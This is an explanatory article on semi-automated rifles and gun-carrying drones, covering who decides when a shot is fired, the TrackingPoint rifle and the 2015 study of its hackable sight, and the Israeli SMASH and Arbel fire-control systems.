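# Semi-automated rifles and gun-carrying drones: who decides when the shot is fired

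## From choosing a target to firing the shot

A semi-automated weapon is a gun, drone or missile whose operator picks the target while a computer does part of the remaining work, sometimes including choosing when to fire. Such weapons include a hunting rifle that went on sale in 2013 and drones in use in 2026.

Almost nothing in an ordinary rifle is automatic. A hunter sees an animal, decides that it is a deer, lines up the sights and pulls the trigger. The bullet leaves the barrel a few thousandths of a second later. Pulling the trigger both makes the decision final and carries it out, so the scene has almost no time to change in between.

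With a semi-automated rifle, the hunter holds the trigger to confirm the target, and the gun fires a little later, when the computer calculates that the bullet will hit. The hunter has decided to kill the deer, but the computer determines when the gun fires. The timing matters if another hunter has just stepped out from behind a tree.

### The steps that automation can pull apart

An attack with an aimed weapon has roughly these parts:

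- Finding: detecting that something is there.
- Identifying: working out what it is, a soldier or a farmer, a tank or a tractor.
- Choosing: deciding to attack this target and not another, or none.
- Marking: showing the weapon which target the person means.
- Permitting: the human act that allows the weapon to fire, such as holding a trigger or approving an engagement on a screen.
- Releasing: the weapon fires.
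- Cancelling: withdrawing permission, or turning the weapon aside, while there is still time.

An ordinary rifle combines several of these steps. The shooter marks the target by pointing the gun, and pulling the trigger both permits and releases the shot. The shooter cancels by not pulling the trigger.

Large military operations have long spread the same work over many people. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) follows a target through NATO's procedure for planned attacks. Staff first locate and describe a candidate. Others check the intelligence behind it and whether it is a lawful military objective, and a commander then ranks and approves it. Before firing, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the approved target. Sari concludes that selecting a target is a chain of activities, each of which a machine could in principle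 take over. Automated tools already help at every stage, though no existing system runs the whole chain.

Sari also distinguishes between two ways an operator can direct a weapon, a distinction that matters a great deal for marking. The operator may send it against a particular target they have already picked out, or give it a target profile, such as "vehicles with these features", and leave it to find something that fits. In the second case, a person chooses the category and the machine finds the instance, although people often say that the machine "selects the target". "Select" can refer to either step, so it helps to ask who did each one.

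Machines took over the releasing step because they are better at it. A fire control system is a sight and computer that work out where a gun must point to hit a target. This calculation is necessary because a bullet does not fly along the line of sight. It drops, the wind pushes it, and a moving target will be somewhere else when the bullet arrives. A skilled shooter corrects for all this from experience, while a fire control system takes measurements and calculates the correction.

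Even people who know where to aim are surprisingly bad at firing when the gun is pointing there. Breathing, pulse and tired muscles make the aim wander across the target and off it again. A shooter who waits for the sights to line up before pulling the trigger is reacting to what they saw about a fifth of a second earlier, and the pull itself can move the barrel slightly. A computer that already has permission to fire can predict when the aim will next cross the right point and release the shot then, although this doesn't make it any better at judging whether to shoot.

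### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on these weapons classifies them by a human's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines three categories. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can do both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and attacks targets without any human input or interaction.

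The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. In a follow-up briefing, Human Rights Watch (2013) used "fully autonomous" for out-of-the-loop weapons and also for weapons that nominally have a supervisor but whose supervision is too limited to matter.

The US military has its own terms. In the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. An essay on the law and policy site Just Security, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, matches the two vocabularies. "In the loop" is roughly semi-autonomous. "On the loop" is closest to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised,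 which is a type of autonomous weapon. (US policy does not actually demand a human in the loop, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out against a common belief.)

The same weapon can belong to different categories, depending on how people use it as well as on what it can do. The *Just Security* essay gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that, in the field, the operator still made the final decision to engage or abort.

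The more serious problem for a weapon that delays its own shot is that these categories concern who picks the target and have little to do with time. A rifle that fires when its computer finds the aim right has a human in the loop. It is also semi-autonomous in US terms, because the directive lets a machine time the shot if an operator selected the target. Both labels would still be accurate if the shot came ten minutes after the operator gave permission.

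### Meaningful human control

A pledge of "human control" can be just as uninformative. In 2013 British ministers were promising that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on harm from weapons, observed that nobody imagines a weapon operating without a human setting at least some parameters of its mission, so some human control is present even in the cases that worry people most. The group called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" in *Killer Robots* (2013), the paper usually credited with bringing the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate.

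Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, and the effects the weapon will have there. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several targets, but said control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require new consideration of the target and context.

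UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that others were using the phrase without the words "over individual attacks", so that it could refer to control over a weapon system, over some of its functions or over each attack. These are quite different demands, because an army might control a weapon well by testing it and restricting where it goes, and still have nobody looking at the target when it fires.

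A later briefing from Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and experiments can partly show whether someone in that position really decides anything. What the person must do to have control is a philosophical question, and two philosophers at Delft have given the most developed answer.

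In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow from theories of free will the view that people are responsible for an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is properly their own. They treat the weapon as part of that process and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

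Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is whether it would still do so if the circumstances changed. If children were at the target, would the system detect them? If their presence gave the commander a reason to stop, would the attack stop? A good record of hits does not answer these questions. One image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

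Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of driving well at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Tracing can fail even when no one means harm. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, then no one understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it.

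Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide close to the time of each attack. Roorda argued instead that following NATO's targeting procedures beforehand can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They argue that control does not require a person to be near the attack in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires.

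This dispute matters little for a rifle that waits one second, because its user decides very close to the shot, but it matters a great deal for a drone that flies on for minutes without a link. For such a drone, the case for distant control is strongest in simple surroundings. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often with a human supervising. A commander is unlikely to have reason to reconsider an attack on an incoming missile, but is more likely to have one when the target is a person on foot.

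Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who is guilty of knowingly using an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack may still be fully in control of it.

### What can change while the machine waits

Take a person walking at 1.4 metres a second, an ordinary pace, and multiply by the delay between permission and impact.

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.28 metres in 0.2 seconds. That is about the depth of a body seen from the side, so if the person is crossing the line of fire, a shot aimed at their earlier position could easily miss. In 1.6 seconds they move 2.2 metres, or about three steps, which is enough to go through a doorway. In a minute they move 84 metres, most of the length of a football pitch.

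Software that tracks the marked figure from one image to the next can keep correcting the aim as the figure moves, and over these delays it may well do so better than a person would. But everyone else in the scene can move just as far. A bystander two metres from the line of fire can be in it 1.6 seconds later, and a system that tracks only the marked figure would not hold fire in response.

Tracking a person does not show what that person is doing. When someone drops a weapon and raises both hands, the point of aim barely moves, but the reason for shooting is gone. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons struggle to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, or to tell civilians from combatants. In a working paper for the Geneva talks on such weapons, the ICRC (2026) links those designed to attack people with possible violations of the ban on "no quarter", which means refusing to spare those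 who surrender. A rifle that only times its shot is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, but it has the same weakness while it waits to fire, unless its designers have built in a check for surrender or its user is still watching and can call off the shot.

How much the delay matters therefore depends on what a person could have done in that time. In 0.2 seconds, they could do almost nothing. A shooter with an ordinary rifle who saw the target's hands go up at that instant would probably still fire, because their finger would already be moving. In 1.6 seconds, an attentive person can see the change and react, so if letting go of the trigger cancels the shot, the person can respond even though the machine can't. If letting go does nothing, the machine may fire after its user has decided against it. After a minute, the person who gave permission may know nothing about what is happening at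 the scene.

Longer delays can make it unclear what the permission covered. The *Just Security* essay gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks sighted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, because the commander approved an attack on a group that no longer exists in the form the commander saw.

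Four questions help to separate the human part from the machine's part in any of these weapons:

1. What did the person mark? It may have been one man in a sight, or a description that fits many things.
2. What did the person permit? Holding a trigger for one shot is a much smaller permission than approving any attack within an area for the next half hour.
3. What did the machine choose? In some weapons this is only the instant of release. In others it includes which target to hit.
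4. Who could still stop it, and until when? Nobody can call back a bullet. An operator can call off a drone, but only while the link holds and somebody is watching.

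## The TrackingPoint rifle and what its trigger guaranteed

TrackingPoint, a start-up in Austin, Texas, was the first company to sell a rifle that timed its own shot. Its founder, John McHale, had spent decades in computer networking. On a hunting trip to Tanzania, he got within about 300 yards of a gazelle and missed it twice because he could not hold the gun steady enough to hit a four-inch area. On the way home, according to Scientific American's *Now you're a sharpshooter*, he began to think about how technology could make up for his lack of skill.

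US Army researchers had tried something similar in the 1990s. Conant (2014), in *Army researchers inspire commercial rifle fire control systems*, describes a prototype for snipers with a switch where the trigger should be. The soldier armed the system with the switch, and the machine then pulled the trigger. This was one of the features users liked least. TrackingPoint left the trigger under the shooter's finger, and Raymond Von Wahlde, an engineer who had worked on the Army project, wrote to the company to praise the solution as elegant.

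The rifle went on sale on 15 May 2013, at up to $22,000 according to KPBS's *Wired And Fired* (2013). Within months the top model cost $27,500. By January 2014 the company had sold about 500, mostly to wealthy safari hunters and elderly hunters, a company official said in Fox News' *U.S. military begins testing smart rifles*. (Sales figures for this company don't agree very well. An anonymous insider put the total at about 300 as late as the third quarter of 2014, according to Hunting Retailer's *TrackingPoint Misses Its Shot*.)

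The US Army bought six of TrackingPoint's fire control systems to evaluate, a spokesman confirmed in *Army Testing Tracking Point Smart-Rifle Tech* (2014). Oren Schauble, who handled the company's marketing, said the product was for average soldiers who might need to shoot at sniper range without sniper training. He played down the purchase in Vice's *The US Army Is Now Field-Testing Smart Rifles*, saying the military was evaluating a few sights and had no contract. In 2017 TrackingPoint showed rifles it had fitted out for Air Force rescue units, but the large military orders for sights that delay the shot went to other companies.

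### From the tag to the shot

The shooter looked into the sight and saw a video image of the target. They placed a dot on the point they wanted to hit and pressed a button beside the trigger. This tagged the point, and the tag stayed on it when the rifle moved. The computer measured the distance, worked out how far the bullet would drop, and displayed crosshairs away from the tag. The shooter then held the trigger down and moved the rifle until the crosshairs reached the tag. The rifle fired when the two met. *Scientific American*'s reporter compared this to a petrol nozzle clicking off when the tank is full. She had handled a gun only twice before, and she hit a target 750 yards away at her first attempt.

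KPBS told listeners that the shooter pulls the trigger "but the gun decides when to shoot". This is only partly right, because the rifle could not move itself. The shooter brought about the moment of firing by swinging the rifle into line, and the computer withheld the shot until then. The company called its product a "precision guided firearm", but Popular Science's *‘Intelligent’ Rifle Lets You Pre-Tag Your Target, Then Fire When Ready* pointed out that the shooter is sort of guided, while the gun and bullet are not.

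According to Marks (2013), in *'Self-aiming' rifle turns novices into expert snipers*, the computer made the trigger harder to pull and eased it only when the crosshairs covered the tag, so the shooter still had to finish the pull. A shooter who changed their mind could let go or keep the crosshairs away from the tag. Fox News instead says that the shooter lines up the crosshairs and then releases the trigger to fire. If that were true, letting go would cause the shot instead of cancelling it. But the other people who describe firing the rifle, including a couple who owned one, all say that they held the trigger until the rifle fired.

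The wait between permission and release was therefore relatively harmless. It lasted as long as the shooter took to line up the rifle, and the shooter watched the crosshairs close in on the target the whole time. If a second deer walked in front of the first, the shooter had a fair chance of noticing in time.

The rifle could not correct a shot after the bullet had left the barrel. Snow notes in *TrackingPoint Field Test* that the bullet from one of the models takes over a second to travel 800 yards, and that an animal can move far enough in that time to turn a lethal shot into a wounding one. Ordinary rifles have the same problem, but it matters more here because the computer made 800-yard shots possible for people who would otherwise never have tried them.

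### What "on target" meant

The rifle would not fire unless someone was holding the trigger and, in guided mode, the crosshairs were on the tag. Many people took the second guarantee to mean that the rifle could not miss. One experienced shooter reported in *HUNTING Debate*, from Petersen's Hunting, that missing was nearly impossible.

But where the computer drew the crosshairs depended on the numbers it had. It measured most of these itself, but the shooter had to judge the wind and enter it by hand. When Snow shot a nilgai, a large antelope, at 486 yards, the rifle fired when it was supposed to, with the crosshairs on the tag, but the bullet landed a couple of inches further right than he wanted because he had entered too little wind. The error didn't matter much in this case (the animal ran about 50 yards and fell).

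The company's own figures also show that a hit was not guaranteed. Oren Schauble put the chance of a first-shot hit at 1,000 yards at about 70 percent for inexperienced shooters, compared with 20 to 30 percent for military snipers. By his account, only one or two of about 70 people at one press day missed a target at about 980 yards. These figures come from someone selling the rifle. *Army Testing Tracking Point Smart-Rifle Tech* describes a first-shot hit by its writer, who did not know whether staff had set the rifle up for it beforehand. Still, enough novices hit distant targets in front of reporters that the improvement was probably large.

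Shooters could avoid even the delay by using the sight's traditional mode, which had plain crosshairs and let the rifle fire as soon as they pulled the trigger. Semi-automatic models from 2014 added a "free fire" mode. Slashdot's *Point-and-Shoot* describes how the shooter tagged a target once and could then fire directly as often as they liked, with every shot relying on the calculations from that first tag. In this mode the computer did not hold back a badly aimed shot, and the calculations were out of date if the target had since moved nearer or further away.

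Originally, a shooter could tag an animal, see where the tag had landed, and then decide whether to pull the trigger. According to DSIAC's *TrackingPoint’s New 300BLK and Para-rescue DMR SR-25 Rifles* (2017), new software let the trigger pull place the tag. This saves time when a target is moving, but it also means that the shooter has started to permit the shot before seeing what they have marked.

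### Fair chase and cleaner kills

Hunters argued about the rifle from its first day on sale. The usual objection was that it violated "fair chase", the principle that an animal should have a real chance of getting away. One hunter told KPBS that using the system took no skill and was like shooting fish in a barrel. The Boone and Crockett Club, which keeps records of North American big game, would not accept an animal shot with the rifle. David Taylor of the Countryside Alliance, a British pro-hunting group, was happy to see the technology in target shooting. But he told Marks that it had no place in hunting, where trained people already made clean kills.

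TrackingPoint replied that its rifle was the more ethical choice because it wounded fewer animals. Lawrence Keane of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the American firearms trade association, added that hunters had once made the same complaints about telescopic sights, which almost every deer hunter now uses.

The company's argument is convincing if hunters shoot from the same distance as before. At 300 yards, a rifle that won't fire while its owner's aim is wandering should wound fewer gazelles than McHale's did. But TrackingPoint sold the rifle on its range, and a longer shot gives the wind more time to push the bullet off course and the animal more time to move. The company seems to have recognised this, since it capped the range of each model to discourage excessively long shots at game. Whether the rifle wounds fewer animals overall depends on how much further its owners shoot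 with it.

New Hampshire banned such rifles for hunting from 4 May 2015 (Portland Press Herald, *New Hampshire bans drones for hunting*, 2015). Most attendees at the public hearing that January had opposed the rifles (Lessard, *Hunters Concerned About Some Tech, But Approve Banning Drones And Smart Rifles*, 2015). Under the rule, hunting guns may be fired "only by humanly controlled, manually-operated mechanical triggers", though officials can waive this for some hunters (New Hampshire Fish and Game Department, *Smart Rifles*). The rule requires a person to control when the gun fires as well as whether it does. TrackingPoint could have argued that its trigger was humanly controlled because nothing happened unless a person pulled it, but that would have met only the second requirement.

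### The 2015 security study

Early security worries were about who might get hold of the rifle. Noel Sharkey, who studies smart weapons at the University of Sheffield, told Marks that anyone could now be an accurate assassin at long range. Trevor Burrus of the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, answered that criminals seldom use rifles, which are hard to conceal, and were unlikely to start with one this expensive. The company pointed to a passcode that locked the guided aiming, though the rifle still worked as an ordinary gun without the code.

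A passcode is meant to stop the wrong person from using the rifle. It is less help against someone who changes what the shot will do while the rightful owner is firing. Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger, a married couple who work in computer security, bought a TrackingPoint rifle for $13,000 and studied it on and off for about a year. They presented their findings in *When IoT Attacks* (Auger and Sandvik, 2015) at the Black Hat security conference in August.

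They found that an outsider could alter the sight's calculations so that the bullet missed the tag. In one demonstration, the shooter tagged one target and hit the bullseye of another, 2.5 feet to the left. An outsider could also lock the trigger or disable the sight, and some changes stayed in the rifle after the outsider left. Sandvik told Threatpost that the shooter would see no sign of any of this until shots began to miss.

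They could not fire the rifle, because it would not shoot without a finger on the trigger, whatever the software did. The Register (2015) stressed this in a scornful article about the research.

The practical danger was small, as the researchers themselves said. To interfere with a shot, an intruder had to be nearby, and the owner had to have switched on the rifle's wireless connection, which was off by default. By then there were only about a thousand of the rifles. "I wouldn't be particularly worried," Auger said in SecurityWeek's *Foray Into US Life Led Hacker Couple to Crack Smart Rifle*, adding that almost nobody used the wireless feature. But the same connection also let a hunting guide watch the shooter's view on a tablet, which Snow thought invaluable for making sure the hunter had picked the right animal.

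### McHale's reply

McHale answered that "the fundamentals of shooting don't change even if the gun is hacked". According to Guns & Ammo's *TrackingPoint Rifle Hacked*, he said the shooter still has to pull the trigger, is responsible for pointing the rifle in a safe direction, and must make sure the sight points where the gun does.

He has a point about safe directions. Any rifle can miss, so hunters learn to consider what is around and behind an animal before they fire. A hunter who shoots only with an empty hillside behind the deer will harm no one if a tampered sight sends the bullet 2.5 feet wide.

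This protection gets weaker with distance. If the researchers' shot was at 50 yards, the range in a demonstration Sandvik later showed, then an error of 2.5 feet is about one degree, which becomes 25 feet at 500 yards. A hunter can keep a deer's immediate surroundings clear, but it's much harder to be sure of everything within 25 feet of a deer a quarter of a mile away. A soldier or police officer often can't choose who is standing near the target.

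The last part of McHale's reply, about the sight pointing where the gun does, is the least convincing. The owner of an ordinary rifle checks this by firing at paper, and the result holds unless something knocks the sight. Software can change after the check, and the shooter then has little to go on except the display, which comes from the same computer. An odd correction doesn't look suspicious either, because this sight moves the crosshairs off the tag before every long shot. In Sandvik's demonstration, the crosshairs jumped well to the right, and the shooter lined them up again as usual. Someone who knew the rifle well might have questioned the jump. Sandvik said in OutdoorHub's *How Two Hackers Took Control of a TrackingPoint Rifle Through Wi-Fi* (2015) that most people probably wouldn't notice because they would be concentrating on the shot.

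McHale's reply conflates two kinds of security. The first is that the weapon never fires without a human act. The rifle had this, and experts failed to break it in a year of trying. The second is that the shot fired is the one the person meant to allow. This requires the tag, the calculation and the display to be correct. The trigger protects none of them, so an attacker could change the shot without bypassing the trigger.

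In terms of the four questions about who decides what, the shooter with the tampered rifle still marked a target, permitted one shot at it, and could have stopped at any time before the rifle fired. But they had no reason to stop, because they had no way of knowing that the bullet would hit the wrong target. It is hard to hold them responsible for that, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition rules out this kind of case.

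The finding about the locked trigger shows the opposite failure, in which a person decides to shoot and the rifle doesn't fire. A hunter would lose a deer, but a soldier under fire could be killed, and an army has to weigh that risk before it uses software that can hold back a shot.

Owners could not detect or repair the fault themselves, so they needed TrackingPoint to fix it. The company did not answer the researchers for about six months, until a journalist asked about their work. It then promised to mail customers a software fix. In a later talk, *10 Things I Learned From Hacking A Linux-Powered Rifle*, Sandvik said that the fix never came. TrackingPoint put a notice on its website telling owners that they could keep using the wireless connection if they were confident that there were no hackers within 100 feet. Sandvik also said that the company had secured the rifle fairly well compared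 with other internet-connected products.

TrackingPoint was poorly placed to do more. It had dismissed 45 employees early in 2015, mainly from research and development, and had stopped taking orders that May because of financial difficulty. It later resumed business and released new models. In November 2018, a newly formed Florida company bought all of TrackingPoint's assets, including its patents (Talon Precision Optics, 2018). A partner firm took over support for the rifles TrackingPoint had already sold.

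## SMASH and Arbel: military rifles that delay the shot

Two Israeli companies sell armies equipment that delays a rifle's shot, as TrackingPoint's did for hunters. Smart Shooter's SMASH is a sight that recognises objects in view, follows the one the soldier has locked onto, and lets the rifle fire only when it predicts a hit. With Arbel, a trigger system from Israel Weapon Industries (IWI), the soldier fires the first shot normally and the system times the later shots by how the gun is moving. Arbel can't detect the target.

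Smart Shooter and IWI both set out to help soldiers who shoot badly because they are tired, frightened or out of practice. In 2006 the Israeli army called up Michal Mor's husband at short notice for the Second Lebanon War. Mor, an engineer who had worked with missile technology, saw that infantry lacked the precision of missiles and that reservists had little time to relearn how to shoot, according to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Startup Turns Small Arms Into ‘Smart’ Weapons to Take Down Drones* (2022). She co-founded Smart Shooter five years later. Mönch's *IWI introduces next-generation computerized weapon system* reports that IWI designed Arbel for use against enemies who show themselves for only about three seconds. So both products were first meant for human targets, although armies now want them mainly for shooting down small drones.

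### SMASH follows the target

SMASH's software searches the view through the sight and draws a box around a possible target. The soldier uses a switch to select a target and lock onto it, and the rifle then fires only when the sight is aligned for a hit (Wasserbly, 2023). Fiorenza reports in *UK procures Smash C-UAS fire-control system* that a British soldier who demonstrated the sight said it releases the trigger only if an optimum shot is possible.

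As with TrackingPoint's rifle, the soldier has to line the gun up with the target and can stop the shot by pointing it elsewhere, and presumably also by releasing the trigger. The main difference is that SMASH users lock onto something the software has already picked out, while TrackingPoint's hunters could mark anything they saw.

Descriptions of SMASH seem to disagree about whether it fires by itself. In Fox News' *U.S. Army deploys cutting-edge $13M smart rifle scopes*, "the system controls the trigger" once a drone is locked in. In a US Army photo caption reprinted by B2BLocal, the sight's functions "fire automatically at its targets". But according to an award profile of Smart Shooter in Army Technology, the technology "never fires autonomously". These descriptions are compatible if the first two refer to releasing the shot and the third refers to permitting it, which still requires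 a soldier to pull the trigger.

Smart Shooter's own example of a gunman hiding behind a hostage is much harder than shooting down a drone. The soldier selects the gunman and pulls the trigger, and the computer makes "the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". A computer may well be better than a nervous shooter at firing the instant the gunman's head is exposed. But the hostage is moving too, and Smart Shooter's description includes no check on where the hostage is. If the software tracks only the gunman, the rifle could fire when he is exposed but the hostage is directly behind him.

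### Arbel follows the soldier's hands

With Arbel, the soldier aims through any ordinary sight and fires. The first shot is purely mechanical. If the soldier keeps the trigger pulled, the system measures how the gun is moving and releases each further shot when it calculates that a hit is most likely.

Accounts differ on what Arbel compares this movement with. Kotlarski (2024) writes that it reads how the shooter presents the weapon just before the first shot, and fires again when the weapon points in "the optimal direction". This suggests that the gun stores a direction and fires again when it returns to it. IWI's director for Europe, who gives only his first name, Semion, denied this in all4shooters' *IWI Arbel computerised weapon system*. He said that Arbel neither relies on nor assesses the first shot. A soldier who misses can correct the aim while holding the trigger, and the system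 will fire once the gun is steady again.

Semion's account is more convincing because he is describing his own company's product, and because a remembered direction would be useless against a drone, which will have moved by the second shot.

He also said, less convincingly, that Arbel waits until the gun is "back on target". Arbel has no information about where the target is, so it can't detect this. It can distinguish deliberate movement, such as a smooth swing after a drone, from the wobble caused by recoil, breathing or tired muscles. Soldiers try to keep their sights on the target, so a gun that has stopped wobbling is probably pointing where its user wants. Arbel in effect relies on the user to be right about where that should be.

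The assumption matters most when the target is moving. If a bullet takes a quarter of a second to arrive, a drone crossing at 15 metres a second will have moved nearly four metres, so the shooter has to aim that far ahead of it. SMASH calculates this distance, but an Arbel user has to judge it. Someone who consistently aims only two metres ahead will shoot behind the drone every time, even if each shot is steady and well timed.

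The version IWI makes for its Negev light machine gun works differently. It slows the rate of fire so that the gun stays under control, and the gunner can hold the trigger down instead of firing in short bursts.

### A wrong lock and a steady aim at the wrong person

SMASH can follow the wrong target. The soldier may lock onto the wrong person in a group. Tracking software in general can also switch from one object to another when the two cross, so the lock may start on a gunman and end on someone who walked past him. The soldier can see the box move, but has to notice and react before the sights line up.

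Arbel can't make this mistake because it doesn't track targets, but that also means it can't detect when a target has gone. Suppose a soldier fires at a man in a doorway and keeps the trigger pulled. The man ducks inside and someone who lives there steps out. If the gun is steady, the next shot goes through the doorway. A SMASH sight should hold fire if it has lost track of the man.

A soldier who swings from one target to another while holding the trigger runs a similar risk. IWI's system treats a deliberate change of target as good gun handling, which it usually is. But if the soldier pauses halfway with a comrade in the sights, the gun is steady and could fire.

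In both cases the soldier is watching and can release the trigger. Semion told Ynet (*‘One bullet will not be enough’*) that Arbel can bring down a drone with as few as four or five rounds, which takes two to three seconds. In that time a bystander could walk into the line of fire, but an attentive soldier could also stop shooting.

However, Arbel changes what a soldier has to do to stop firing. An ordinary rifle firing single shots needs a new trigger pull for each one, so a soldier who hesitates doesn't fire, whereas Arbel's shots continue unless the soldier releases the trigger. An instructor at IWI's range told Ynet's reporter to hold the trigger all the way back and "let the gun shoot by itself". Semion praised the system to The Jerusalem Post, saying it "allows the soldier to stop thinking about firing".

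Automatic fire already works this way, but much faster. An Arbel user fires fewer rounds than a soldier holding down the trigger of an ordinary automatic rifle, and has more time to stop between rounds. So whether Arbel gives its user more or less control depends on how the user would otherwise shoot.

IWI's chief product officer, identified only as Adam in NDTV's *Israel Is Turning Rifles Into Drone Interceptors*, criticized sights like SMASH because optical detection can fail in bad visibility. He added that systems which need a lock often prevent the user from shooting, "which is dangerous in rapidly changing battlefield scenarios". He is selling a rival product, but a rifle that blocks bad shots will indeed sometimes block a good one. Arbel avoids this for the first shot by not interfering with it.

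### Who has bought them, and for what

The British Army bought SMASH to shoot down drones, the purpose given in the title of the Ministry of Defence's contract notice, *Counter-small Unmanned Aerial System (C-sUAS) Smart Weapon Sight (SWS)* (2023). The first order, announced in the British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army’s close combat soldiers*, was for 225 sights for £4.6 million, under a five-year agreement worth up to £20 million. Fiorenza later reported an order of 500, with one sight going to each platoon of 16 Air Assault Brigade. One sight per platoon is sensible for defence against the occasional drone, but an army that wanted to change how its infantry shoot at people would need many more.

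American purchases grew quickly. In October 2023 a Smart Shooter manager told Wasserbly that US sales were "in the hundreds". By September 2026 the company said the US military was using thousands of its systems, according to Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026). That month the US task force responsible for defence against small drones signed a three-year agreement with Smart Shooter worth up to $150 million, which does not commit the government to spending any particular amount. The agreement supports a programme to protect US forces, bases and critical infrastructure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems*. A European NATO member placed a smaller order, worth $1.1 million, at the end of November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli company Smart Shooter wins $1.1 million NATO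 counter-drone contract*.

Israel's army has issued SMASH sights to all its infantry brigades for use against threats on the ground as well as drones, according to Army Technology. Mor told The Washington Post that the sight helps soldiers hit targets ranging from a tiny drone to a sniper running across a rooftop (*Israeli military tech start ups cash in on two years of war*, 2026). Smart Shooter also puts the technology on remote weapon stations and, as Lappin and Binnie (2022) reported, on a small drone that carries a gun.

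Israeli soldiers first used Arbel in Gaza in October 2023, according to Kotlarski. IWI told Ynet that it launched the product in 2024, after the events in Israel delayed a launch planned for late 2023. Both dates can be right, because IWI also said that it gives systems to users early to get feedback from the field. Arbel's performance in Gaza is less clear. IWI calls it combat-proven in *Israeli AI Turns Standard Rifles into Drone Killers* (Benson and Novoselsky, 2026), but when Ynet asked for operational figures, Semion said that the company keeps "a healthy distance" from such details.

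IWI now sells Arbel mainly as a defence against drones. The Jerusalem Post reported in *Thailand receives IWI's ARBEL anti-drone solution* that Thailand's defence ministry received it in October 2026 and fitted it to rifles its troops already had. IWI officials regard this as a real-world endorsement, Terrill (2026) reports in *Israeli defense company says this trigger is programmed to shoot drones*.

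### How well they shoot

Most of the published performance figures come from the makers. Journalists saw a few results themselves, but IWI ran the demonstrations. The 95 percent figure for SMASH comes from Egozi's *SmartShooter Further Expands AI-Powered Fire-Control Systems for Frontline Counter-Drone Operations*, and details of the 400-metre trials come from Techtime's *Smart Shooter Unveils Smart Sight for Heavy Machine Guns*.

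| System | Result against drones | Who reports it | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMASH | Hit probability up "by up to 95%" at 200 m | Maker, in Egozi | Small drones; no test described |
| SMASH | Range of 250 m by day, 100 m by night | Maker, in Fiorenza | No test described |
| SMASH | Hits at up to 400 m | Maker, in Techtime | Trials with hand-held, vehicle-mounted and remote-controlled weapons |
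| Arbel | Hits at 450 m by day, about 250 m by night | Maker, in Ynet | Company tests; thermal sight at night |
| Arbel | Four hits from five shots at 100 m | Speaker at a demonstration, in Ynet | IWI's own range |
| Arbel | More than twice the hits of continuous fire | NDTV | Shooting range; target type and distance not given |

The 95 percent figure is hard to interpret. Raising the chance of a hit by 95 percent would almost double it, for example from one in five to about two in five. But a summary on Smart Shooter's *In the Press* page describes a 95 percent chance of hitting. Egozi also repeats a claim that the system "quadruples" the probability of a hit. Those two claims are compatible if shooters hit about 24 percent of the time without SMASH, which is possible. Without a description of the test, though, it isn't clear which claim the company is making, or whether it is counting single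 shots or whole encounters with a drone.

The 400-metre result comes from the first trials of SMASH on a heavy machine gun, so it shouldn't be read as the range of a soldier's rifle either. Smart Shooter's summary links the result to heavy machine guns and vehicle mounts.

IWI often cites an improvement of two to three times, but accounts differ on what improves. Kotlarski applies the figure to the accuracy of follow-up shots, and The Jerusalem Post applies it to the probability of hitting still or moving targets. Mönch gives it as an increase of up to three times in "lethality, accuracy, and survivability". Range tests could support the first two claims, but they can't show that soldiers are three times as likely to survive.

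NDTV's comparison is the most useful Arbel result because it has a baseline, but that baseline is continuous fire, which is easy to beat because recoil keeps pushing the gun off target. A comparison with trained soldiers firing deliberate single shots would better show how much the computer adds. The demonstrations also used drones that were easy targets. IWI told Ynet that it uses only the simplest and smallest ones to show the idea.

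Even so, both systems probably help. They correct known weaknesses in human shooting, and armies that tried SMASH have kept ordering it. The British order, for example, came after the Yorkshire Regiment tested it in 2022, according to Forces News. How much the systems help in combat is much less certain.

### Fewer stray rounds

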